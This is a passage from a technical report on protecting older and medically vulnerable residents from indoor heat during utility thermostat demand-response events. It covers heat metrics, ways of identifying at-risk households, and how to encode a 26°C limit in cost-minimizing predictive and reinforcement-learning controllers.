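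| Standard effective temperature | All of these plus clothing and activity, converted to the temperature of a standard room that would feel the same | Four kinds of sensor and assumptions about the person |
| Modelled core temperature | How one body would warm up over time | All of the above, plus age, weight and health |

The most serious problem with a limit on air temperature alone is that it ignores humidity. At 82°F (27.8°C), raising the relative humidity from 45% to 75% raises the heat index from about 82°F to about 88°F (31°C). An air conditioner removes moisture as it runs, so when an event switches it off, the room can become more humid while the thermostat still shows an acceptable temperature. Health Canada left humidity out of its limit because too few studies had tested it together with indoor temperature.

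Air movement also makes it harder to set a limit. *Thermal and Perceptual Responses of Older Adults With Fan Use* reports that a fan eased the strain on older people's hearts in hot, humid conditions but tripled it in very hot, dry ones. The heat index would not reflect these effects because it doesn't account for changes in air movement.

Modelled core temperature describes the body directly, but choosing a limit for it is difficult. *Core temperature and heart rate at the upper limit* (Bernard, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) traces the familiar figure of 38°C to a 1969 WHO report on heat at work. In the pedestal-fan trial, older people whose core temperature started near 37°C took about eight hours in 36°C heat to reach 38°C. A controller with a 38°C limit could therefore leave an old person in a 36°C room for most of a day. The model would also need medical details that a utility should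 not hold.

Air temperature with a humidity check is the practical choice, because many smart thermostats already record both and the trials report their conditions using the same measures. Placement matters as much as the type of sensor, since a thermostat in a shaded hallway can show a temperature well below that of a west-facing bedroom. Los Angeles County measures in the center of the room, three feet above the floor. New Westminster measures at about 1.5 meters, away from windows, sunlight and appliances.

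### Duration and hot nights

A limit also needs a time. Degree-hours above the limit combine the two:

degree-hours = sum over all hours of (room temperature − limit), counting only the hours above the limit

Two hours at 29°C and twelve hours at 26.5°C both add up to six degree-hours above a 26°C limit. No trial has compared these exposures, but they probably differ in risk. Half a degree above the limit is within the error of many thermostats and is unlikely to do much harm by itself. Three degrees above it makes the heart work harder straight away, which could matter to someone with heart failure, although a healthy person's core temperature would not rise far in two hours.

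More seriously, the measure can give a dangerous temperature the same score as a milder one. One hour at 32°C and six hours at 27°C both come to six degree-hours, but only 32°C is above Health Canada's critical threshold. Degree-hours are useful for comparing homes and adding up exposure over a season, but they need to be paired with a maximum temperature.

Degree-hours accumulate quickly overnight. A four-hour event at 28°C adds eight degree-hours, while a bedroom that stays at 28°C from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. adds 20, or 60 over three nights. Buildings hold their heat after the air outside has cooled, and without enough cooling they get warmer each day of a heat wave. The person inside loses the hours in which the body would normally recover. Among 113 older people in the Netherlands, each extra degree indoors raised the risk of disturbed sleep by 24%, according to the WHO guidelines. An event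 that ends at 9 p.m. can add to this if the air conditioner needs several hours to cool the bedroom again.

*Impacts of indoor high temperature on cardiovascular health among community-dwelling adults*, a review, describes an observational study in which older people's heart rates rose with the temperature of their bedrooms at night. It also describes a Taiwanese study in which emergency visits for heart problems increased once homes had accumulated more than 62 degree-hours in the hot season, at indoor temperatures of 27°C and above. If only the degrees above 27°C count, eight four-hour events at 29°C would total 64 degree-hours. That is a reason to keep a running total for each home, but not to adopt 62 as a limit, because studies in New York found no clear link between indoor heat and such visits.

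Trials sometimes report degree-hours of core temperature, which are different from degree-hours of room temperature. In *Foot immersion with and without neck cooling reduces self-reported environmental symptoms*, six degree-hours over a six-hour exposure means that core temperature averaged 1°C above its starting point. Six degree-hours of room temperature is a far milder exposure.

### Cost and acclimatization

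Landlords and city officials object that a strict limit is unaffordable. The City of Toronto's *Follow Up on 2026.EX31.2* (2026) estimates that one air conditioner for every rental home without cooling would cost about C$500 million, and that permanent systems that cool whole homes would cost C$14 billion. Nine in ten landlords consulted said they would try to pass the cost on to tenants. Older apartment towers may need new wiring. The city council endorsed a 26°C limit in 2024 but still has no general rule for rentals. The city expects a final version of the rule by June 2027.

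These costs are for installing cooling in homes that have none. A thermostat program reaches only homes that already have cooling, so an indoor heat limit costs the utility only the value of the demand reduction it gives up. At the peak price during the June 2025 heat wave, leaving one home out of a four-hour event would cost the utility less than $5 in electricity.

The objection is stronger if the limit applies to everyone. A home normally kept at 78°F (25.6°C) is less than 0.5°C below the 26°C limit, so a universal limit would end most events in such homes and make rotating outages more likely. Applying the limit only to people at high risk would sacrifice much less of the reduction in demand. If one enrolled home in six had to stay at its usual setting, the utility would need a fifth more homes to get the same reduction.

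Acclimatization is a better argument against a single temperature limit. People's bodies and habits adapt to the climate they live in. The outdoor temperature above which deaths begin to rise averages 23.3°C in northern continental cities and 29.4°C in Mediterranean ones, according to the WHO guidelines. All the Ottawa volunteers came from one cool region, and the researchers consider their results most applicable there and in neighboring parts of Canada and the United States. El Paso's 90°F limit may therefore be less risky than the Ottawa results suggest.

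But people adapt to heat through exposure, and an older person in Phoenix who spends the summer in air conditioning may get very little exposure. In Japan, the electricity-saving campaign did more harm in the hotter prefectures, which suggests that living in a hot place is not enough protection. Full adaptation to a new climate can take years, and heat waves early in the season are deadlier because people have had no time to adjust. A utility should not assume a higher limit just because its region is hot, though a health agency there could justify one with local evidence.

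### A limit that a controller can use

For people at high risk, the evidence supports a rule like this:

| Part of the limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Population | Anyone aged 60 or over, and younger people with heart or lung disease, dementia, or medicines that impair sweating or circulation |
| Measure | Air temperature in the room the person is using, which at night is the bedroom |
| Value | 26°C (79°F) |
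| Duration | No planned time above the limit, day or night; if the room exceeds it anyway, cooling resumes and the system records the degree-hours |
| Margin for error | The controller plans for no more than 25°C (77°F) at the thermostat, and does not raise the setpoint when relative humidity is above 60% |
| Homes already above the limit | No increase at all |

The margin and the humidity cutoff are matters of judgment. If a thermostat reads half a degree low and is in a hallway half a degree cooler than the bedroom, those two errors use up the whole margin. A home with a bigger difference between hallway and bedroom needs a sensor in the bedroom. The 60% humidity cutoff is a precaution, since the Ottawa trial tested only 45%. A home that is normally at 24°C (75°F) could still take part in an event, but its temperature could rise by only one degree instead of the usual two. People who are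 severely frail should stay out of events, because even 26°C may be too warm for them.

For everyone else, 82°F (27.8°C) is a reasonable ceiling during an event. California's housing department chose that figure to protect most people, including older people, so it also gives some protection to a frail resident the utility has not identified. It is a compromise, and it falls in the range the Ottawa trial did not test.

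During a shutoff or rotating outage, when there is no thermostat setpoint to cap, the limit is used to estimate how many hours a home can go without power before it becomes too hot. If power does not return in time, it is also used to count the degree-hours above the limit.

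## Finding the households that need protection

A 26°C limit for people at high risk works only if the company controlling the thermostats knows which homes they live in. The company usually has an address, a device number and the name of whoever signed up. These records don't show, for example, that the account holder's grandmother lives there and has heart failure. Utilities and aggregators have six main ways to find such households.

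| Method | How it works | Who it misses | Who it wrongly includes | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The sign-up form asks about age and illness | People who do not see themselves as vulnerable, or who fall ill later | People who misread the question | Low: residents choose what to disclose |
| Doctor's certificate | A clinician confirms the condition on a form | People without a regular doctor, or who never return the form | People who have since recovered | Moderate: the utility learns about an illness |
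| Medical register | The utility flags the accounts of people who apply | People who have never heard of it or do not fit its categories | People who have moved away or died | Moderate: a lasting list of sick people's addresses |
| Insurance claims | A health agency finds people whose insurer paid for a powered device | People with other insurance, and sick people with no device | People who have stopped using the device | High for names, low for area totals |
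| Heat-vulnerability map | An index scores each area on age, income, housing and similar data | Frail people in low-scoring areas | Healthy people in high-scoring areas | Low |
| Thermostat or meter data | Software looks for patterns that suggest illness or a hot room | Homes with no suitable device or an unusual pattern | Homes with the same pattern for a harmless reason | High: residents may not know about it |

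### Asking residents

Households sign up for voluntary thermostat programs, so the simplest way to find those that need protection is to ask on the sign-up form. The wording matters because many people with relevant needs don't consider themselves vulnerable. Logan, Rundblad and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing health inequalities in disasters*, surveyed 5,148 British adults. Only 58% of those who would call themselves disabled considered themselves vulnerable in a disaster, as did only 40% of those who need equipment to manage their body temperature because of a medical condition. Logan and colleagues recommend naming the specific need instead. A form could ask whether anyone at home is 60 or over, has heart or lung disease, or takes medicine that reduces sweating.

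Age is probably the most useful single thing to ask about. All the estimated additional deaths in Japan's electricity-saving campaign were among people over 65, and people can give their age without revealing a diagnosis. Arkansas's shutoff rules already protect customers who are 65 or over or disabled when forecasters expect 95°F (35°C), according to RMI's *Disconnection Protections* (2025). But asking about age won't identify a 45-year-old with heart failure, and a form filled in once will miss anyone who falls ill or moves in later.

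From December 2027, Australian electricity retailers must ask all new customers whether they need life-support protection and check every year that existing entries are still correct. AEMC's *Improving life support processes* (2026), a rule from Australia's energy market commission, sets these requirements.

### How much proof to require

Requiring a doctor's certificate keeps ineligible people off a list, but it also excludes some who are eligible. Australia has more than 225,000 customers registered for life support, and 70,000 of them, nearly a third, have not supplied medical confirmation. The Australian Energy Market Commission decided not to make retailers remove them, partly because some people cannot easily get a doctor to complete the form. Energy Consumers Australia (2026) likewise wants regulators to put safety ahead of the register's accuracy.

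An accurate register also protects people, however. If it lists many people who no longer need help, emergency crews may take too long to reach those who still do. The new Australian form will let a doctor mark a condition as life-threatening, which should help utilities set priorities in an outage. Everyone on the register will keep the same legal protection. The ombudsman EWON (2026) points out that repeated checks are a burden on people whose health will not improve, and suggests a permanent certificate for them.

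California's utilities stopped requiring certificates during the pandemic. Enrollment in one utility's medical program then rose 9.5% in about seven months, compared with 3.8% over six months two years earlier, according to the state regulator's draft *Resolution E-5169* (CPUC, 2021). The certificate requirement may therefore have been keeping eligible people out. But the utilities objected that nobody knew how many of the new enrollees qualified, and the pandemic could have raised enrollment in other ways.

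How much proof a utility should require depends on how much money it would lose by protecting a household that doesn't need it. Leaving a healthy household out of a thermostat event costs the utility a few dollars at most, so it makes sense to take the resident's word. Protecting a household from shutoff can cost the company months of unpaid bills. According to USA Today Network's *Power of Life*, Texas regulators rejected a ban on disconnecting registered patients because it would let them "use electricity without paying for it".

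### What medical registers cover

Most medical registers began as a way to give discounts or warn people about outages, and their categories reflect that. California's program, Medical Baseline, offers advance notice of outages and extra energy at the lowest rate. CPUC's *Medical Baseline* lists life-threatening illness, multiple sclerosis, a weakened immune system and the use of life-support equipment among the qualifying conditions, but not old age.

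In July 2021 the program had 464,737 customers, or 2.7% of all customers of the state's four large energy utilities. The utilities did not know how many people were eligible, so they could not calculate what share of them had enrolled. The customer total also includes customers of a gas-only company, few of whom qualify. A study by the utility PG&E found that two-thirds of eligible customers did not know the program existed. The regulator proposed enrollment goals 7 to 9% above earlier levels, which would still leave only around 3% of customers in the program.

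New York's figures are similarly low. Dominianni, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 887 people by telephone for *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* (2018). In households where someone depended on an electric medical device, only 40% said that person was on a utility's notification list. The survey reached 77 such households, and only 12% of the people sampled responded, so the true share could easily be 30% or 50%.

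Britain's published coverage is much higher. National Grid's *Our support reaches 3 million customers as vulnerability programme delivers record year* reports that 88% of eligible households in its area are on the Priority Services Register, which offers extra help in power cuts. But in the survey by Logan and colleagues, only 32% of people who rely on powered medical equipment at home said anyone in their household was on such a register. The figure was 25% among people who need equipment to manage their temperature.

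The survey and National Grid's figure could both be partly right. The survey dates from 2022 and the figure from 2025–26, and some people may not know they are on the register. The companies also count everyone who is eligible, not just people with medical equipment. However, the companies have a financial interest in a high number. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026), from Britain's energy regulator, describes an incentive for helping vulnerable customers, under which the networks earned more than £25 million in the first assessment. The incentive gives more weight to the register's reach than to any other measure.

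The British register is also very broad. It accepts anyone of pension age, families with toddlers and people who need documents translated. As many as 40% of British households could be eligible, according to Ofgem research reported by the trade publication Current±. National Grid has three million registered customers and eight million connected properties. If an aggregator excluded every registered customer from thermostat events, it could lose more than a third of its demand reduction, some of it from homes at no special risk from heat.

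Logan and colleagues found no sign that people missing from registers were more likely than registered people to have their own backup power. Among people who needed backup power for medical equipment or refrigerated medicine, 29% of those without it were on a register, compared with 34% of those who had it.

Being on a register does not guarantee power either. PG&E warns Medical Baseline customers that it can disconnect them if they stop paying. In Houston, the utility CenterPoint encourages people who rely on powered medical equipment to apply for Texas's "critical care" status, but the status does not ensure that their power stays on, KHOU reports.

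### Insurance claims

Claims data can identify people who have never applied to a register. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, keeps a record when it pays for an oxygen machine. The federal health department (HHS) publishes monthly totals of these records by area in *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography*.

The method grew out of a problem in New Orleans, where the city's health commissioner, Karen DeSalvo, went door to door looking for people with medical needs after a hurricane in 2012 (Pew Charitable Trusts, *How Hurricane Responders Track People Whose Lives Depend on Power*, 2017). The following year, DeSalvo, Lurie and colleagues tested the use of Medicare claims in an emergency drill (*Using medicare data to identify individuals who are electricity dependent*, 2014).

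The federal emPOWER program covers 3.9 million people who rely on powered equipment and essential health services, according to the State of Connecticut's *United States Health and Human Services emPOWER Datasets*. But *Identification of medical devices using machine learning on distribution feeder data* (2022) cites an estimate that millions more depend on such equipment and do not appear on the program's map, which is limited to Medicare. Owning a device is also a poor marker of vulnerability to heat, because a person with heart failure may take medication but have no powered equipment.

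Estimates of how many households depend on an electric medical device vary widely. *Knowledge gained from a 31-h power outage in Berlin Köpenick* describes a 2012 German survey in which 1.4% of households relied on life-critical equipment that runs on mains power. In the New York survey, 9% of respondents lived with someone who depended on an electric medical device. Much of the difference is probably due to how the questions were worded, since "life-critical" excludes many devices.

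Disability advocates have objected to using claims data to find individuals. One called it "invasive" in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Others feared that officials would force people into unsuitable shelters, or that people would wrongly expect to be rescued because the data was incomplete. Federal officials decided not to identify people with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. In its planning data, HHS masks some zip codes and removes other details that could identify someone.

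A utility that receives only totals can use them to check how complete its own register is, but not to exempt a particular home. If claims show 300 people with powered devices in a zip code and the register lists 90, the register is missing most of them. Utilities have already used the totals to decide where to restore power first, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. CenterPoint told KHOU that it does not use Medicare data to locate customers with powered devices.

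### What a neighborhood average hides

Vulnerability maps help officials decide where to open cooling centers or send staff. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* combined a social vulnerability index with records of outages lasting eight hours or more. Counties that scored high on both were mostly in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and Michigan, and had more poverty and more mobile homes than other counties.

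These maps don't show which homes a thermostat controller should spare. A 90-year-old living alone on a street of young families barely changes the neighborhood's average age. Area warnings such as California's CalHeatScore have the same limitation.

In a hypothetical program with 100,000 enrolled homes, 8,000 contain someone at medical risk. The share is 14% in the highest-scoring fifth of neighborhoods and 6.5% elsewhere. Exempting that whole fifth would protect 2,800 at-risk homes but miss the other 5,200, because most at-risk homes are outside the neighborhoods with the highest rate. It would also exempt 17,200 homes where nobody is at risk.

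### Reading thermostats and meters

Software could in principle find people who have never filled in a form. The machine-learning proposal looks for medical devices in data from distribution feeders, the lines that each supply many homes. This data can help estimate how many devices are on a line, but not whose they are. Data from a household meter could link a device to one address, but an oxygen machine's electricity use may look much like a dehumidifier's. Also, people who signed up for a bill credit didn't agree to medical screening.

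A safer use of a predictive model is to decide whom to contact. PG&E built a "propensity model" that estimates from customers' characteristics who probably qualifies for Medical Baseline but has not enrolled. The company uses it to target publicity, so a wrong guess does little more than waste a letter. Using a model to remove people's protection would require far stronger evidence.

Low electricity use is especially easy to misread. Two homes might each draw 0.3 kilowatts at 5 p.m. on a 100°F (38°C) day, one because it is empty and the other because an 80-year-old has switched off the air conditioner to save money. An algorithm that sees only the meter data would class both as thrifty, and might choose the second for more events because its resident seems to manage without cooling. In the time-of-use pilot in the American Southwest, small bill increases hid a similar problem among low-income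 households.

Override records can also be misleading about who needs protection. Aggregators prefer homes that stay in an event until the end, so software trained on past events may favor people who never touch the thermostat. Some of them are comfortable, but others have dementia or cannot reach the controls. Indoor temperature is a better guide. An occupied room at 88°F (31°C) with the air conditioning off needs attention whoever lives there, and software can detect this without medical information.

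Many of the poorest households have no smart-thermostat data. In *Smart Thermostats*, a report for the National Consumer Law Center, Lusson (2020) found that 40% of American households with incomes below $20,000 had no internet subscription. Lusson also warns that estimates of thermostat savings often assume people go out during the day, while many older and disabled people stay at home. Most smart-thermostat programs don't reach homes without internet, but those homes still face shutoffs and rotating outages.

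### What Texas requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1699* calls for a residential demand response program that does not "impact the critical needs of vulnerable populations". The Public Utility Commission of Texas put this into practice in December 2024, but for a narrower group. Its *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.186* says a program must not "adversely impact" the needs of customers with critical-care or chronic-condition status.

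Electricity retailers asked whether they could still enroll such customers. The commission replied that they could, as long as they had adequate safeguards and told customers how to leave the program or opt out of a single event. The rule does not define adequate safeguards. It sets no maximum indoor temperature or event length, and it does not require retailers to look for sick people who lack the official status.

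Texas lets medical customers choose whether to take part, which respects those who want the payment and can manage the risk. But an opt-out, like an override button, does little for people who do not notice the heat. The rule also sets a goal of cutting participating homes' demand by 20% at the daily peak. Retailers must report which homes they used and when. They need not report indoor temperatures, so the commission could check whether a program met its energy goal but not whether it kept people safe.

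### Excluding some homes or limiting every event

In the surveys, roughly 25 to 40% of people with medical needs were on a register. If a register lists 30% of the 8,000 at-risk homes in the illustrative program, it protects 2,400 and leaves 5,600 unprotected. The alternative is to apply the 82°F (27.8°C) ceiling to every home.

To compare them, suppose an event raises the temperature by 4°F and saves 0.9 kilowatts in each home that takes the full increase. Three-quarters of homes are normally at 78°F, 15% at 80°F and 10% at 82°F, and homes at risk are distributed in the same way. A smaller increase saves proportionally less.

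| Policy | Homes at risk still in events | Of these, homes pushed above 82°F | Reduction in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8,000 | 2,000 | 90 MW |
| Exclude homes on the register | 5,600 | 1,400 | 88 MW |
| 82°F ceiling for every home | 8,000 | 0 | 74 MW |
| Both | 5,600 | 0 | 72 MW |

Excluding registered homes sacrifices little demand reduction, mainly because it protects so few people. The ceiling sacrifices about 16 megawatts, although the real loss would probably be smaller because homes at 80 or 82°F already use less cooling. But it protects people the utility has never identified, including those who fall ill the day before an event.

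Logan and colleagues argue for measures that protect everyone, with lists only as a supplement, because most people at risk are not on the lists and needing help is common. Targeting a minority makes little sense when vulnerability is defined so broadly that 64% of their survey respondents had at least one characteristic planners associate with it. In New York, 38% belonged to at least one of three groups: people over 65, people living with someone who needed daily assistance, and people living with someone who depended on an electric device.

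But an 82°F ceiling is still too warm for many people in the 5,600 unregistered homes, most of which would warm from 78°F to 82°F during an event. Since a 26°C (79°F) limit for everyone would end most events, it is better to keep the ceiling for every home and add the stricter limit wherever someone reports a risk. If questions at enrollment identified 6,000 of the 8,000 homes, excluding all of them would reduce the power savings by at most 5.4 megawatts, and the ceiling would still partly protect the other 2,000.

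The case for a list is stronger when the power is off altogether. A thermostat ceiling cannot protect anyone during a shutoff or a rotating outage, and a utility needs names and addresses to call or visit the people in most danger.

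## Writing the heat limit into a cost-minimizing controller

Many thermostat programs could enforce an indoor heat limit with one line of code that rejects any setpoint above it. This is harder for a controller that minimizes cost, because it chooses a new setpoint every hour or so from forecasts of price and weather. Its designer has to write the limit in the same mathematical terms as the cost, and how they write it largely determines how hot a home gets when electricity is most expensive.

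### What the controller solves

Most of these controllers use model predictive control. The software measures the indoor temperature, takes in forecasts, and calculates the cheapest plan for the coming hours, often 24. It carries out the first step of the plan, then measures again and makes a new one. In simplified form, the problem is:

minimize: sum over steps k of (pₖ × Pₖ × Δt)

subject to: Tₖ₊₁ = a × Tₖ + (1 − a) × [T_out + R × (G − COP × Pₖ)]

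and: 0 ≤ Pₖ ≤ P_max

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| k, Δt | Number of the time step, and its length in hours | Δt varies |
| pₖ | Price of electricity | $5 per kWh |
| Pₖ, P_max | Power the air conditioner draws, and the most it can draw | 0 to 3 kW |
| Tₖ | Indoor temperature | Starts at 24°C |
| T_out | Outdoor temperature | 38°C |
| G | Heat from sun, people and appliances | 2 kW |
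| COP | Heat removed per unit of electricity | 3 |
| R | Thermal resistance: degrees of extra warmth for each kilowatt of heat | 2°C per kW |
| a | Share of the gap to the final temperature that remains after one step | Depends on the home |

The sum is the electricity bill, the equation models how the home warms, and the last line keeps the air conditioner within its capacity. Nothing in this formulation protects the resident, so the cheapest plan is never to cool. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in winter, in a simulated Brussels house. When the penalty for a cold house was very small, the cheapest plan was to leave the heating off, and the house built up 2,390 degree-hours outside its comfort range in two weeks.

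### How fast a home warms

The model comes from a heat balance:

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + G − COP × P

C is the home's heat capacity, the number of kilowatt-hours that warm it by one degree, and dT/dt is the rate of warming in degrees per hour. If the weather and the air conditioner's power stay constant, the home warms until the right-hand side reaches zero. That happens at the final temperature:

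T_eq = T_out + R × (G − COP × P)

Putting this back into the balance gives dT/dt = (T_eq − T)/τ, where τ = R × C is the time constant in hours. The rate of warming is proportional to the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially:

T(t) = T_eq − (T_eq − T_0)e^(−t/τ)

T_0 is the starting temperature and t is the time in hours. After one time constant, the indoor temperature has moved 63% of the way from T_0 to its final value. The controller's equation is the same formula applied one step at a time, with a = e^(−Δt/τ).

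With cooling off, the example home's temperature approaches 38 + 2 × 2 = 42°C. At full power, the air conditioner removes 9 kW of heat and holds the home at 24°C. Two such homes could differ only in heat capacity, with one built of heavy masonry and the other of light materials.

| Cooling off from 24°C, final temperature 42°C | 20-hour time constant | 5-hour time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 26°C after | 2.4 hours | 35 minutes |
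| Temperature after four hours | 27.3°C | 33.9°C |
| Degree-hours above 26°C in four hours | 1 | 15 |
| Time to reach 26°C after pre-cooling to 22°C | 4.5 hours | 67 minutes |
| Electricity saved in four hours if the home stays at or below 26°C, without pre-cooling | 7.6 of 12 kWh | 2.9 of 12 kWh |

Once a home reaches 26°C, its air conditioner has to run at about 2.7 kW to hold it there, which saves only about 0.3 kW. The heavy home can go without most of its cooling and stay within the limit, and with pre-cooling it can go the whole four hours without any. The light home can cut its cooling only a little, so a utility that treats the two homes alike will overheat the light one.

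### Six ways to write the limit

| Form | What the designer adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Tₖ ≤ T_lim at every step | The software finds no plan if the limit is out of reach |
| Soft penalty | A price for each degree-hour above T_lim | Expensive power outweighs the penalty |
| Probability limit | A cap on the chance that Tₖ exceeds T_lim | The permitted breaches can be deep |
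| Degree-hour budget | A cap on total or average degree-hours | Savings from mild days pay for a heat wave |
| Strict priority | Minimize degree-hours first, then cost | Small excesses can be expensive to avoid |
| Constrained reinforcement learning with a safety filter | A limit during training, and fixed code that checks each command | The filter relies on a correct model and an adequate air conditioner |

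T_lim is the indoor heat limit, here 26°C (79°F) for people at high risk.

### A penalty is a price

A soft penalty replaces the hard limit with Tₖ ≤ T_lim + sₖ, where sₖ is the number of degrees over the limit and cannot be negative. The controller then adds w × sₖ × Δt to the cost, where w is the price in dollars of one degree-hour over the limit.

Switching off a 3 kW air conditioner when power costs $5 per kWh saves $15 an hour. If w is $2, each hour's saving outweighs that hour's penalty until the home is 7.5°C over the limit, at 33.5°C (92°F), well above Health Canada's critical threshold of 31°C. The light home would reach 33.5°C after three hours and 45 minutes.

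At 14 cents per kWh, the saving on electricity outweighs the same penalty only up to 0.2°C over the limit. At the June 2025 wholesale peak of $1.33 per kWh, it outweighs the penalty up to 2°C over. A fixed dollar penalty therefore gives the least protection when power is scarce, which tends to happen on the hottest days, and testing only at normal prices won't reveal this.

The hour-by-hour comparison leaves out the heat that remains after an event. In the light home, four hours without cooling save $60 and add $30 in penalties for 15 degree-hours. But if the weather stayed the same, the air conditioner would need another eight hours at full power to bring the room back to 26°C, adding nearly 24 degree-hours and raising the penalties to $77, more than the saving. A controller that plans only to the end of the event would leave the cooling off throughout, but one that plans through the night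 would restart it sooner. Real nights are cooler, so the room recovers faster, but the plan still needs to include the recovery period.

One remedy is to recalculate the discomfort price regularly, as Pergantis, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) did every 12 hours in an occupied Indiana house in *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning*. Their software tried a range of prices, chose the lowest that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10% on average, and raised that price by a tenth to allow for error. The price was higher on a hot day than on a mild one. A designer could use the same method with degree-hours in place of comfort, though limiting only the average would still allow a few dangerous hours.

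Another remedy is a very large penalty. In predictive control, a penalty proportional to the excess produces the same plan as a hard constraint once w passes a threshold, provided some plan can meet the limit. Engineers call this an exact penalty. The threshold depends on the prices and the home, so the designer has to calculate it for the highest price the market allows. A penalty on the square of the excess is severe for large breaches but almost zero for the first tenth of a degree, so it usually lets the home drift slightly over the limit.

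Liebeskind and colleagues measured what strictness costs. They compared moderate penalties with much stricter versions in the Brussels simulation, which covered heating only.

| Controller | Energy, kWh per square meter | Degree-hours outside the comfort range in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule without forecasts | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive, moderate penalty | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
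| Learned, moderate penalty | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Learned, hard limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |

The hard limit made the predictive controller use about 7% more energy. For this 192-square-meter house, that is 27 kWh over two weeks, or less than $4 at 14 cents per kWh. But avoiding the last few degree-hours took about 13 kWh each. That extra energy is worth using to protect a frail person. For a healthy household, a moderate penalty below a firm ceiling would waste less energy.

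None of the "hard" controllers kept the house within its range all the time. Some test periods began outside the range, and the house had no cooling, so no controller could have complied. The designers had to replace the hard limit with a very large penalty in every case.

### Probabilities and budgets

A probability limit allows for forecast uncertainty by requiring, for example, a 95% chance that the room stays at or below 26°C. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the controller can meet this limit by planning for a maximum of 26 − 1.64σ. For a 99% chance, the multiplier is 2.33. In the Indiana house, the typical error one hour ahead was 0.53°C. Using that as σ, the planned maximum would be 25.1°C for 95% and 24.8°C for 99%. Errors usually grow as forecasts look further ahead, so later hours need a wider margin.

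This method is a good way to choose a margin, but it doesn't define safety well. Five percent of a 90-day summer is 108 hours, which could all fall on four and a half consecutive days of a heat wave. The method also treats a breach of 0.1°C the same as one of 5°C. If a forecast is wrong for a whole city, thousands of homes can exceed the limit at the same time.

A degree-hour budget does count the depth of a breach. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user choose an average amount of excess before the controller starts. After each 15-minute step, the software updates a running balance:

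new balance = old balance + (allowance for the step − actual degree-hours in the step)

The controller relaxes its temperature limits, up to a fixed maximum, when the balance is positive and tightens them when it is negative. The user can understand this more easily than a penalty weight, which produced different amounts of excess in different conditions.

In simulation, violations stayed close to the chosen budgets. With the smallest budget, about half a degree-hour a day, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the standard controller and had 36.2% fewer degree-hours of violation. Shi and Jones then ran three six-day heating tests in an occupied Swiss house. With budgets of 1.4, 2.9 and 4.8 degree-hours a day, violations were 1.4, 2.7 and 2.7 degree-hours a day. The last test stayed well under its budget because the weather was mild.

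The unused balance carries over, which is a problem for health. Suppose a summer version allows 4.8 degree-hours a day and the first ten days are mild. The controller then has 48 unused degree-hours, enough to keep a room at 27°C continuously for about two and a half days. A larger permitted relaxation would allow higher temperatures. A health budget should therefore expire each day and be paired with a maximum temperature. For people at high risk, the budget should be zero because the evidence does not identify a harmless number of degree-hours above 26°C.

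### When no plan can meet the limit

On some days the home will exceed the limit whatever the controller does. If the outdoor temperature in the example rises to 42°C (108°F), the air conditioner can only hold the room at 28°C, even at full power. A controller with a hard constraint then finds no valid plan, and its next action depends on how its code handles that failure, which the designer may have barely considered.

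Pergantis and colleagues had their controller repeat the previous setpoint, which was reasonable in their house because the problem seldom arose there. During a thermostat event, however, the previous setpoint may be the raised one. The rule would then prolong the event because the home was too hot.

Strict priority avoids the problem by solving two problems in order:

1. Find D*, the smallest number of degree-hours above the limit that any plan can achieve.
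2. Among the plans that achieve D*, choose the cheapest.

If the home can stay within the limit, D* is zero and the result is the same as with a hard constraint. If it can't, the controller still produces a plan, and no electricity price can make that plan hotter. The designer should add an earlier step that minimizes time above 31°C, because a degree-hour total doesn't show how long the home is dangerously hot. A small tolerance, perhaps a tenth of a degree-hour, stops the controller from spending heavily on differences too small for the sensor to measure.

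The objection to strict priority is that it puts no upper bound on cost. This is another reason to reserve the 26°C limit for people at high risk and give other homes the 82°F (27.8°C) ceiling.

If the controller cannot keep a home within its limit, it should remove the home from the event at once and return to the resident's usual setpoint or a cooler one. If the problem is forecast, the controller can pre-cool the home while the air conditioner still has spare capacity. It should also alert a staff member, because a resident whose home is at 28°C and warming may need a phone call or a cooler place to go.

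### Learned controllers and safety filters

A reinforcement-learning controller learns a policy, a rule that turns measurements into commands, so it has no explicit plan to constrain. Its designer usually includes comfort as a penalty in the reward instead, which again lets the controller trade comfort against energy cost. As *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out, a penalty also doesn't guarantee that the controller will respect the limit at any particular step.

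Constrained reinforcement learning separates the limit from the reward. The policy minimizes cost while its expected total of breaches stays below a bound d. During training, the software adjusts the penalty weight λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × (estimated breaches − d), kept between zero and a maximum

If the policy breaches the limit too often, λ rises, which increases the penalty for each breach. Liebeskind and colleagues set d to zero, which no policy could achieve in their simulation. In all ten training runs, λ rose to its maximum of 100 and stayed there, so the supposedly hard limit amounted to a large fixed penalty.

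The bound also applies to an average over the training weather. A week of extreme heat is only 2% of a year, so a policy could overheat the home throughout that week and still have a good average. Designers need to train and test policies on heat waves separately.

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the equipment. For a home, the filter can use the warming equation:

allow cooling to stay off only if T_eq − (T_eq − T)e^(−Δt/τ) ≤ T_lim − margin

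T is the current temperature and Δt is the time until the next check. With a check every 15 minutes and no margin, the light home can leave its cooling off only while the room is below about 25.2°C. With hourly checks, it cannot turn the cooling off even at 24°C, because the room would reach 27.3°C before the next check.

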